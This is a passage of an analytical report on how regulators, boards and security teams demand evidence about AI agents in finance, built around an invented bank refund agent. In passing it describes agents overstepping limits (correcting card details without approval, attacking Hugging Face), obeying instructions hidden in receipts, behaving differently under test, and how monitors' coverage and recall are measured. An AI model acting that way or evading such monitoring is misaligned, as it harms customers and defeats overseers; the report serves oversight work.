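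The FCA comes close to demanding evidence over time in one sentence, which says it will assess the services that firms provide through agents, "including how they develop over time". The stated purpose is to make sure that the services keep to regulatory requirements, and the sentence does not require them to improve. A supervisor following this policy would want to see the refund agent's record from January to September to check whether it stopped complying in any month.

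The statement also covers customers who use their own agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on the day the FCA published the statement. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* notes that Meta says Muse can chase refunds. The bank's refund agent may therefore soon receive claims written by software, and the bank has good reason to test the agent again before that happens.

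Other British regulators take a similar position. On 30 October the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom jointly stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. The CMA updated its guidance on consumer law and AI agents the same day. Legal 500 summarises the guidance as advice to train and test agents to respect consumers' rights, keep up regular human oversight and deal with problems promptly. The guidance explains existing law, so a business that follows it is monitoring and correcting its agent to comply with consumer law.

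### What firms say they do

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK finance on 26 October. It received 196 responses, but most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Among the full responses, 80% of firms had deployed agents, mostly to support people who made and carried out the decisions themselves. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents had deployed or planned to deploy agents for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. A bank using the refund agent would therefore be in a small minority. Infosecurity Magazine writes that banks now use agents to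 move money, which is consistent with the survey if only a few banks do so.

The survey suggests that firms put more effort into approving AI than into monitoring it. Controls on data risks before deployment were more common than ongoing monitoring and review. For highly material systems supplied by third parties, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances. A vendor can report how its model performed in its own tests, but it usually can't know whether the bank's staff have stopped reading the files they approve. Lewis Silkin notes, however, that firms increasingly negotiate over audit rights, incident management and model updates.

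### Bank guidance on models

Banks already had rules for systems that can go wrong after approval, because they have long used statistical models to set prices and estimate losses. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk (SS1/23) apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must keep a list of their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them, and keep reviewing them in use. Solicitors Journal notes that the principles do not single out any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI.

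The principles in SS1/23 may not work well for agents in their present form. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, records that several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic. Several also said that firms' traditional way of validating models would not be sustainable as agents spread. It relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which participants thought was no longer practical for complex AI. Some suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on the results of the whole system. This would shift scrutiny from approval to the period afterwards. It would also suit the firms, which find explaining a large model expensive. But their technical point is sound, because nobody can trace how a large language model classified a parcel as lost in the way they can trace a formula for a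 loan.

For American guidance, participants named SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Under it, a bank should examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The bank should also review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. All of this would be sensible for the refund agent.

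It is less clear whether SR 11-7 covers the agent. The letter defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can be qualitative, but the output must be quantitative. A program that estimates a 30% chance that a claim is false clearly fits this definition. The refund agent reads a complaint, decides who is right and sends money, and a bank could argue that this is not an estimate. The definition in SS1/23 includes qualitative outputs, so the agent fits it much better. Supervisors can replace SR 11-7 without new legislation, so an American bank needs to confirm that the 2011 wording still applies before relying on it.

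### Singapore and the securities regulators

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover agents. An institution would list its AI systems, judge how much each one matters, and apply controls throughout its life, including monitoring and managing changes. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider an institution's failure to follow them when assessing it.

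The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), another Singaporean agency, published a voluntary framework for agents in any industry in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers at the start, make named people accountable, test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. Gradual introduction is a partial form of graduated autonomy. The bank might begin with refunds under €50 and raise the limit if the results are good. An organisation that follows this advice needs good evidence before it gives the agent more to do, but the agent could meet that standard at every stage without improving.

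In 2021, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published guidance recommending that its members require investment firms to test their algorithms before use and monitor them continuously afterwards. National regulators decide whether to turn this guidance into rules. It would not affect a refund agent, because it concerns securities markets.

### Where "improvement" appears

The word "improvement" is most prominent in a voluntary standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. Clause 10.1 requires an organisation to "continually improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of the AI management system". That system is the policies, roles and procedures through which the organisation manages its AI, not the AI itself. The clauses on policy and resources also mention continual improvement of the management system.

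A bank can therefore meet clause 10.1 while its agent gets worse. It might cut the time between finding a wrong payment and discussing it from six weeks to one, train its reviewers better and keep a more complete list of its AI tools. These changes would probably help eventually, and they improve the bank's management system even if a new model doubles the number of wrong payments in the same year.

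The standard offers a way to connect the two. An organisation has to set objectives for its AI, make them measurable if practicable, and monitor them. If the bank chooses "fewer wrong refunds per 1,000 claims than last year" as an objective, an auditor can check the bank's progress towards it. But the bank could instead choose "review every incident within five days". The standard leaves the choice largely to the organisation, so anyone who wants evidence about the agent needs to read the objectives as well as the certificate.

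The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, links improvement more closely to the AI itself. One of the outcomes it lists, MANAGE 4.2, begins, "Measurable activities for continual improvements are integrated into AI system updates". Under that wording, the activities have to be measurable, but the updated system doesn't have to perform better. A provider could hold regular sessions with users, log every suggestion and build several into each release, and it would meet the wording even if the releases made more mistakes.

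Another outcome, MEASURE 4.3, is more useful for judging whether an agent has become safer. It calls for an organisation to identify and document "measurable performance improvements or declines", using field data and consultation with the people involved. The bank would have to compare one period with another, which most of the legal duties do not explicitly require, but it could meet the outcome equally well by documenting a decline.

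At least one binding EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), does use the verb "improve". It has applied to EU banks since January 2025 and governs how they manage information technology (IT) risks. The refund agent is an IT system, so DORA applies to the bank's use of it even though the AI Act's high-risk duties do not. Under Article 6, a bank must review its IT risk management framework at least once a year, and the framework "shall be continuously improved" using lessons from implementation and monitoring. Here too, the duty to improve applies to the bank's risk management.

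### The texts sorted by verb

| Text | Who is bound or addressed | Legal force | Date | Main verb and its object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Reassess the risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding | Same | Check and monitor, by making human oversight possible |
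| AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding | Same | Correct the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Binding | Same | Monitor the system |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding | Same; guidance due by 2 September 2027 | Monitor compliance |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding | Same | Correct, after reporting the incident |
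| DORA, Article 6 | EU financial firms | Binding | Applied since January 2025 | Improve the risk framework |
| FCA good-practice paper | UK financial firms | Illustrates existing rules | 19 October 2026 | Monitor results for customers |
| FCA statement on agents | UK financial firms and technology companies | Explains existing rules | 24 November 2026 | Monitor and control the system |
| CMA guidance on agents | Businesses with UK consumers | Explains existing law | Updated 30 October 2026 | Monitor and correct the agent |
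| SS1/23 | Larger UK banks | Supervisory expectation | 2023 | Reassess the model |
| SR 11-7 | US banks | Supervisory guidance | 2011 | Monitor and reassess the model |
| IOSCO guidance | Securities regulators | Recommendation | 2021 | Monitor the algorithm |
| MAS guidelines | Singapore financial institutions | Proposed guidance | November 2025 | Monitor and reassess the system |
| IMDA framework | Any organisation using agents | Voluntary | January 2026 | Check and monitor the agent |
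| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary | December 2023 | Improve the management system |
| NIST framework | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary | January 2023 | Improve, through updates to the AI system |

Assigning one or two verbs to each text involves some judgement. Article 9 could also go under "improve" if a court accepted the argument about the state of the art. Correction is also a kind of improvement, because fixing the rule that let duplicate refunds through makes the bank's agent safer in that respect. But a duty to correct applies only after something has gone wrong, and the bank has met it once the agent complies again.

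### Why so few rules require a safer system

A legal duty to make each agent safer every year would have awkward effects. A bank whose agent made 2,000 wrong payments last year could satisfy the duty and remain far more dangerous than a bank whose agent made two and has little room to improve. Firms would also have a reason to start with a poor agent, or to report a bad first year. When an agent rarely fails, its number of failures varies from year to year by chance, so a regulator would end up punishing firms for bad luck. A fixed standard avoids most of these problems, and a customer who loses money cares more about how often the agent fails than about whether it has improved.

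A fixed standard has its own weakness, because a limit on the error rate allows more wrong payments as the agent handles more claims. Suppose the bank's limit were two wrong payments per 1,000 claims and the agent made 0.8. At 10,000 claims a month, that is 8 wrong payments. If the bank extended the agent to all its card customers and claims rose to 50,000, the same rate would mean 40, and the agent would still comply. A limit on the monthly total would catch this increase, but it would also penalise a bank for having more customers. A supervisor could instead keep the fixed limit and require the bank to explain any worsening within it. The FCA's plan to look at how services develop over time would leave room for this, although the FCA has not said it will require such explanations.

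## What boards ask for

A bank's directors might meet eight times a year. Between quarterly reports, the refund agent handles about 30,000 claims (an invented figure, like all the bank's), so the directors could not review its decisions. Their job is to decide how much risk the bank will accept (its risk appetite), ask managers for reports, and hold those managers to account. The limit of 20 wrong payments a month is a small part of risk appetite, although in practice a committee or senior manager would probably set a limit that detailed.

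Directors ask about trends, exceptions and overdue fixes. A director who has never handled a refund can't tell much from 18 wrong payments in March, but can ask why the number rose from 8 in January. Directors ask about exceptions because they have already delegated everything within the limit. They ask about overdue fixes because each fix has a date that a manager promised to meet, and few people besides the board can press a senior manager who misses it.

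A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, similarly divides the work between boards and managers. It recommends that boards see metrics on critical uses of AI and discuss AI regularly, while managers put the company's risk appetite into practice.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what US directors owe their shareholders. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can breach their duty by failing to set up any system of reporting and control, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Shareholders must show bad faith in either case, so directors who make an honest but poor attempt are not liable.

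The best-known application is Chief Justice Strine's (2019) opinion in *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, which followed a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream that killed three people. The shareholder's complaint alleged that managers had received warnings about food safety, but the board had no committee on the subject and no procedure for hearing about it. A lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was complaining that Blue Bell's monitoring had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed and let the case proceed because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no monitoring system of its own. The ruling did not decide whether the directors were liable.

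Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that the court also held that nominal compliance with food regulations did not imply the board was monitoring food safety. By the same reasoning, a working check on each refund would not show that a bank's board was monitoring its agent.

However, the duty concerns a company's "central compliance risks", according to the judgment quoted in *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022). Food safety is central to a company that only makes ice cream. Card refunds are probably not central to a bank, but an agent that screens payments for money laundering could be.

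In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI doesn't change the legal standard but does change what counts as a warning. He mainly discusses companies that use AI to monitor their own compliance. If such a system drifts or its performance declines, directors who know this and do nothing may be consciously ignoring a red flag. He adds that a fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise. The bank's directors should therefore ask why blocked payments fell from 114 a month to 57 before they welcome the drop.

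A board that receives honest figures on an agent's safety and responds to them in good faith has done its duty under *Caremark*, even if the figures never improve.

### Named managers in Britain

Delaware's courts have extended the duty of oversight to company officers, within their own areas. Britain goes further for banks. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, each of a bank's most senior managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager personally, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

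Buying a system from a supplier does not remove this responsibility. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new IT platform in 2018. The regulator found he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed and supervised the outsourced work.

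The manager responsible for the refund agent therefore has a personal reason to want evidence collected over time. If the agent goes badly wrong, a certificate from January will be much less useful to her than a record showing that she saw wrong payments rise in March, asked why, and restricted the agent in April. The record would help her even if the restriction did not work, because the test is whether she took reasonable steps.

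### Does Provision 29 cover one date or the whole year?

Provision 29 of the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* covers both, but the part that investors are most likely to notice concerns one date. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's regulator of audit and corporate governance, applies the Code to companies in the main listing categories. A company may depart from a provision if it explains why.

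The board must monitor the company's risk management and internal controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The annual report must describe how the board did this and declare whether the company's "material controls" were effective at the balance sheet date, the last day of the financial year. The declaration is a new requirement for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first ones will appear in 2027. The accountancy firm Forvis Mazars notes that an earlier draft referred to continuous monitoring of effectiveness, but the final version does not.

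If a material control was not working on that date, the board must describe the problem and what the company has done or will do to improve the control. RSM, another accountancy firm, says the board must also report any action taken on problems it disclosed before. This helps readers follow problems from one year to the next, but only those the company has already had to disclose.

Many problems will never be reported. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* explains that companies need not report a failure they have fixed by the balance sheet date, unless it has already become public. RSM reads this as requiring the company to have retested the control too, which takes time. Suppose the refund agent's 60 wrong payments in June came from a fault in the pre-action check, and the bank repaired the check in October and retested it in November. The board could properly declare the control effective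 as of 31 December, and shareholders might never learn about the wrong payments.

The bank might not mention the refund agent. The FRC believes most companies have identified 30 to 50 material controls, and some financial firms more. Its guidance lists controls over new technologies such as AI as possible examples, but the board decides which controls are material. Sixty wrong refunds of up to €200 each cost at most €12,000, which is trivial for a bank. The agent would more likely come under a broader control, such as the one over all automated payments.

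According to Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*, external auditors must read the declaration and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit, but they give no opinion on whether the controls work. A director who wants to know how the agent performed in June therefore has to rely on the board's own monitoring.

### When the paperwork is right and the system has changed

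*Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) argues that the date of a declaration is only part of the problem, because a company can keep accurate records of a system that no longer does the same job. Erpenbach founded an institute that studies governance and accountability where people and AI systems make decisions together.

Her argument begins with a system approved for a particular purpose. Ordinary drift, such as a model update or staff relying more on the output, may not trigger a new review. The approval, documentation and risk register entry remain in place but describe a role the system used to have. For example, a tool meant to support a decision can end up determining it because the person who signs it off no longer questions the output. A company might also adopt a model to summarise documents and later use it to rank them, which carries different legal risks.

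Erpenbach concludes that managers and directors can be formally accountable for a system they never reviewed. She proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the company approved it. She wants boards to consider reopening an approval after major model updates, changes of provider or new connections to other tools. At each review, the board would ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether its role still matches the one approved.

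This review would be short and useful for the refund agent. The bank approved the agent to settle refund claims, so its role has changed if it now also corrects card details or informs lending decisions.

Her article is a short essay without data, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen. It also doesn't define a "material" update. If a provider changes its model every month and each change reopens the approval, the board will either spend much of its time on approvals or stop reading them. The bank would need to decide in advance which changes managers can approve without the board. An agent can also pass a functional continuity review while getting worse, because it still has the same role if it settles the same claims with twice as many errors.

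An opinion article in Gulf News points out that a passed test may describe a version that no longer exists. It argues that a pass can be more dangerous than a failure, because a failure gets attention while everybody moves on after a pass. It suggests that directors ask when the test was passed, for which version of the process, and what has changed since.

According to Mondaq's *Reporting Under Provision 29 UK Corporate Governance Code*, the FRC accepts in its cyber security guidance that assurance at one date doesn't imply lasting protection, but still expects companies to consider reasonable changes in cyber risk when they design and review their controls.

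### What boards receive

Surveys show that directors discuss AI much more than they used to, but the surveys are weak evidence about what boards learn about agents. The National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, surveyed 132 directors of listed companies in June 2026. Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 65% put AI among the top five business issues on their agendas, up from 27% in a survey in early 2025.

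Far fewer boards discuss AI routinely. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) takes its figure from a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide, which the consultancy ran with BoardProspects in late 2025. Protiviti stresses that 63% of organisations with high returns on AI discuss it at every meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. But Protiviti sells governance advice, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a board has more reason to discuss AI when the company has invested heavily in it and the investment is paying off.

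PwC, which sells advice to boards, surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). It concluded that boards are still developing the "information flows" they need to oversee AI. Many boards are also not recruiting for this task. When asked about their next board candidate, 81% of directors called fit with the board's culture very important, but only 27% said the same of specialised expertise, such as in AI or cyber security.

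Managers may not have this information to give their boards. The Gulf News article cites a survey of more than 800 leaders in IT or governance, risk and compliance, only 34% of whom said their organisation keeps a formal inventory of AI models. The figure needs some caution because the author's own organisation commissioned the survey and the article recommends using AI agents to monitor controls. If it is even roughly right, many companies could not tell their boards which model an agent was using last quarter.

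Companies' public reports have changed faster. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. In Britain, the FRC reviewed reports by 100 listed companies and found that 68 considered AI in their risk framework, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026). However, a company can disclose a risk in one sentence without its directors seeing a figure for how often an agent fails.

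### A one-page report on the refund agent

The bank's July to September report to the board's risk committee might look like this. Every figure is invented.

| Item | Refund agent, July to September |
|---|---|
| Scope and volume | Handles card-refund claims and pays up to €200 on its own. 30,000 claims, the same as last quarter. |
| Incident rate | 117 wrong payments, or 3.9 per 1,000 claims (95% range: 3.2 to 4.7). By month: 49, 38, 30. Last quarter: 4.5 per 1,000. January baseline: 0.8. Over the limit of 20 a month since April. |
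| Severity | €9,400 paid wrongly, of which the bank has recovered €5,900. Largest payment: €195. Eleven payments went to a stranger's card. |
| Changes since the last report | The provider replaced the model on 12 August. The bank finished retesting on 26 August, so the agent ran on an untested model for two weeks. |
| Overdue fixes | 2 of 7. Shops' own refunds still reach the bank's records late (due 31 July, head of payments). Staff still approve large claims without opening the file (due 31 August, head of customer service). |
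| Autonomy widened or withdrawn | Nothing widened. On 14 July the bank stopped the agent correcting customers' card details, which it had done since May without the committee's approval. |
| Decision sought | Cut the agent's limit from €200 to €50 until it makes fewer than 2 wrong payments per 1,000 claims for two months in a row. Staff would handle about 3,500 more claims a month. |

The page includes the January baseline so that nobody mistakes the fall since June for an improvement since approval. The range beside the rate allows for chance variation in a count of this size. Last quarter's rate of 4.5 is within that range, so the two quarterly rates alone are weak evidence of improvement. The page also includes monthly figures because the fall from 60 in June to 30 in September is stronger evidence.

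The decision refers to a rate because the agent could meet a monthly limit without improving, just by handling fewer claims. If staff took over 3,500 of the 10,000 monthly claims, the agent would keep 6,500. At September's rate of 3 wrong payments per 1,000, and assuming that errors are equally common in small and large claims, it would make 19.5 wrong payments a month, which would put it back under the limit of 20.

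If the page had only a green circle and the words "100% of actions checked", the committee would have seen the same 100% in January, when 8 wrong payments got through, and in June, when 60 did, because the check ran before every payment in both months. The figure measures how often the check ran, not how many violations it missed. It would also have been 100% during the two weeks on an untested model, and it would leave out any payment that bypassed the check.

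The share of known violations the check missed, alongside the number of attempts, would be a better figure for the check. But the committee has limited time, and wrong payments per 1,000 claims is closer to what customers experience.

### False comfort and micromanagement

Directors may get drawn into running the refund desk. The agent's errors cost €9,400 in the quarter, before recoveries, and it is hard to justify spending even ten minutes of a large bank's full board meeting on that. In a Board Intelligence survey cited by Associations Now, 41% of directors said their board already spends at least half its meeting time reviewing past performance. Board Intelligence sells software for board papers, so it benefits if existing papers look bad, but the finding is plausible. A&O Shearman also warns companies against letting "impractical, resource-heavy governance" paralyse them.

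For a small agent, the objection is mostly right. The full board should hear about the refund agent only if something in its record matters elsewhere. The two untested weeks might qualify, since the same gap would be much more serious in an agent that makes credit decisions. The report can also reduce micromanagement if the committee agrees in advance what happens when an agent exceeds its limit. Managers can then restrict the agent in April without waiting for a meeting, and the committee only has to ask whether they did.

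False comfort is harder to prevent. The people who run the agent usually supply the figures, and after several good quarters directors may read the page as quickly as the bank's staff approve refunds. Naming the owner of each overdue fix helps, because a missed deadline is hard to present as good news. But the page can only include failures that somebody has detected. Wrong refunds for late parcels, which no rule forbids, won't be among the 117. Matera suggests comparing a monitoring system's reports with outside signs of trouble, such as regulators' inquiries and whistleblowers' complaints. The bank's committee could easily do this by asking whether complaints from shops had risen while the reported number of wrong payments fell.

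Directors also have a self-interested reason to avoid detailed reports. As Matera notes in CLS Blue Sky Blog, a board cannot consciously disregard a warning it never receives. If a committee reads that an agent has been over its limit for six months and does nothing, the report becomes evidence against it. *Marchand* removes much of this incentive where a risk is central to the company, because having no reporting system is then itself a breach. It does much less for something as minor as card refunds, where the pressure to ask for reports is more likely to come from the senior manager named in the statement of responsibilities.

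## What security teams ask for

Security teams want both kinds of evidence about an agent, and they want it far more often than a board does. They assume that every system has weaknesses, so they measure how quickly the organisation notices and repairs a failure. This approach suits agents well, but a team can become very fast at repairing failures without the agent failing any less often.

### The Five Eyes guidance makes both demands

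The main official text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK).

For single actions, the agencies recommend that a central service verify an agent's identity and authority at every request. In their hypothetical example, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts up and keeps relying on that initial authorization. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses that access to manage customers' accounts, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are.

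The agencies recommend giving an agent autonomy in stages, and evaluating it continuously to decide when it may do more and when to roll back its autonomy after failures. They want regular red-team exercises, in which testers attack the agent as a criminal would, and tests of whether the agent can get round its safeguards. The results should "guide the development of stronger security measures".

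If the bank had followed this advice, it would probably have cut the refund agent's €200 limit in the spring, when wrong payments first passed 20 a month, rather than proposing to the board's committee after September that the limit be cut. An agent that gets worse can lose autonomy under this advice even if it hasn't broken the law. However, the agencies want stronger controls around the agent. An agent could keep the same autonomy and error rate for years without going against the guidance.

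The agencies acknowledge that the evidence may be weak. Small changes in wording can alter the results of a security evaluation, results vary between scenarios, and tests only partly capture real conditions of use. They write that such gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently during testing.

Because the same document calls these evaluations unreliable, one sensible approach is to require more evidence to increase an agent's autonomy than to reduce it. A single bad test could be enough to lower the refund agent's limit, but raising it should take several months of good results on real claims as well as good test results. The agencies are more cautious, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until methods and standards mature. The Australian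 Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this in July, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, saying that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance do.

Whether refunds are low-risk is debatable. Each payment is small and the bank can often recover it, but the agent also reads account records and moves money. Letting it correct card details was clearly outside the guidance. A bank that followed the guidance literally might let the agent recommend refunds and leave staff to pay them.

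### How fast the bank finds, contains and fixes a failure

Security teams have long timed their responses to ordinary break-ins, and they can do the same for agent failures. Suppose the refund agent receives a forged letter on 20 June, changes a customer's card details and sends her €180 refund to a thief. The pre-action check allows the payment because it matches the card on file, which the agent has just changed. The customer complains on 10 July. On 14 July the bank stops the agent from changing card details. Staff then review every card the agent has changed since May, and finish on 18 September.

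| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | This incident (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | the first wrong payment goes out | somebody at the bank notices | 20 days |
| Time to contain | somebody notices | the agent can no longer do it | 4 days |
| Time to fix | somebody notices | the bank has removed the cause and its effects | 70 days |

The four-day containment time is misleading. The agent could not change any more cards after 14 July, but the details it had already changed stayed on file. Seven of the quarter's 11 payments to strangers' cards went out after that date, the last on 9 September. Containment took 61 days if it means that customers stop losing money.

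"Detect" is just as ambiguous. OpenAI took about two weeks to detect the message board its agents were using before they attacked Hugging Face, if "detect" means that someone saw the problem, but almost ten weeks if it means that the people in charge understood it.

Delay does more harm with agents because they work so quickly. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) cites a finding by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, thinks that is far too slow for agents. At about 330 claims a day, the refund agent would handle some 22,000 claims in 67 days.

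The average time to detect incidents can also rise because monitoring has improved. Suppose the bank finds three incidents in a quarter, each after two days. A new search then finds a fourth that began 90 days earlier, which raises the average from 2 days to 24. The average also leaves out incidents that nobody finds.

Security teams also count repeat findings, meaning failures with a cause they have already recorded. Suppose 19 of September's 30 wrong payments had known causes, mostly shops' own refunds reaching the bank late. This would suggest staff were correcting individual payments without removing the cause. The count depends on how broadly the bank defines a cause. If it records every failure as "agent error", nearly every failure is a repeat.

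Faster detection and containment reduce the harm from each failure, but they mostly reflect how well the bank's staff perform. A fall in repeat findings is better evidence about the agent because it suggests that particular failures have stopped happening.

### A dated list of open weaknesses

Most security teams keep a list of weaknesses they have found but not yet fixed. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use, calls this list a plan of action and milestones. Under its older rules, FedRAMP gave companies 30 days from discovery to fix critical and high risks, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for low ones.

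The format makes delays hard to hide. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP POA&M Template*, a vendor's guide, says each entry must name the person or role accountable for the fix and give the date the weakness was first found. Nobody may change that date later. Each entry also has at least two dated milestones. If a date slips, the company records the change in a separate column and keeps the original date.

Four of the seven entries on the bank's list might look like this on 30 September. All the details are invented.

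| Weakness | Found | Severity | Due | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops' own refunds reach the bank's records late | 2 May | Moderate | 31 July | Head of payments | Overdue |
| Staff approve large claims without opening the file | 2 June | Moderate | 31 August | Head of customer service | Overdue |
| The agent changes card details on the strength of a letter | 10 July | Moderate | 8 October | Head of card services | Closed 18 September |
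| The new model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in receipts | 20 August | High, now moderate | 19 September to reduce the risk | Head of security | Risk reduced 12 September; waiting for the provider |

The severity rating sets the deadline for a fix, so the person responsible for the fix has a reason to prefer a lower rating, and somebody else should choose it. The bank rated the card fraud weakness moderate and fixed it in 70 days, within the 90-day limit. If the bank had rated the weakness high, the fix would have been 40 days late.

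In the fourth entry, as is common with agents, only the provider can retrain the model, but the bank can't simply wait. FedRAMP's older rules required a company in this position to use other controls to reduce a high risk to a moderate one within 30 days, and to ask the supplier about progress at least once a month. The weakness stayed on the list as an open risk. The bank could comply by having a simple program read each receipt and pass the agent only the shop, date and amount.

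FedRAMP is now replacing this system with its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* rules, which require companies to find, rank and fix weaknesses continuously through automated systems. The rules are mandatory from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Most of FedRAMP's longer-established services relied on monthly scanning, which FedRAMP calls "insufficient". The change follows a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to FedRAMP, the directive ranks weaknesses by how exposed they are to the public, whether attackers already exploit them, whether an attack can be automated and how much damage it could do. By those criteria, the bank should have dealt with the receipts first, because any customer can upload one and software can upload thousands.

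Ignyte, which sells compliance software, writes that the 2026 rules let providers accept low-ranked weaknesses instead of fixing them. This is reasonable, since no organisation fixes everything, but providers then need to record who accepted each weakness and when.

The length of the list is weak evidence of how safe the agent is, because the bank could halve it by fixing weaknesses or by no longer looking for new ones. The dates are more informative because they show whether the bank acts on the weaknesses it knows about.

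### How two AI developers watch their own agents

Anthropic and Google both treat their internal agents somewhat like employees who might go wrong. Clinton says Anthropic's security team asks four questions before approving an agent. For the refund agent, the answers might be:

- **What does it read that an attacker could have written?** Every claim and every receipt.
- **What can it do, and on whose behalf?** It can pay up to €200 at a time in the bank's name.
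- **How much damage could it do?** If someone hijacked it and it paid €200 on all 10,000 claims in a month, it would pay out €2 million. The limit on each payment wouldn't prevent that, so the bank also needs a limit on the total.
- **What can the security team see?** The team needs to be able to tell the agent's actions from those of staff, in the same system it uses to investigate other incidents.

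Anthropic then usually gives an agent to a small group and monitors its records before widening access. Clinton also wants an off switch for agents across the whole organisation, with narrower ones for particular groups and functions. He argues that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't govern systems that change more often than that.

His best evidence comes from an agent that helps Anthropic respond to technical incidents. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from one Claude model to a newer one without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked another agent to write the repair, which it had never done before. A person reviewed the code before it went live, and the company later made such cooperation a regular part of the process.

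Clinton concludes that organisations should limit what an agent can reach, whatever they believe the current model can do. The case supports this conclusion but undermines his claim that an agent has almost no agent-specific risk if it reads nothing an attacker could have written. The agent in the incident read only internal material and still did something nobody expected. The outcome was harmless because the agent had limited permissions, and with wider ones it might have caused real damage.

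Google DeepMind has more explicit measures. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a plan for trusted AI systems to review the reasoning and actions of Google's own agents. The company tracks coverage (the share of activity it monitors), recall (the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches) and time to response.

A bank could measure recall by planting bad claims. If it slips 50 forged claims among the real ones and the monitor catches 40, recall is 80%. If the monitor reads only 60% of claims, and bad ones are equally common among the rest, it will catch

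0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

of them. A bank that reported only the 80% would be hiding the larger gap. Recall on planted claims may also be too optimistic, because staff can only plant the kinds of failure they have thought of.

Google varies its response with the possible harm. Reviewers can check low-risk, reversible actions later and correct any problems, but the monitor has to intervene before an especially dangerous action happens. The bank could apply the same rule by reviewing €45 refunds the next day but holding any change to a customer's card until someone has confirmed it.

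A prototype of delayed monitoring has analysed a million tasks by coding agents. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it, and few suggested hostile intent. Shah and Flynn do not give figures for coverage, recall or response time, so outsiders can't tell how well the monitoring works.

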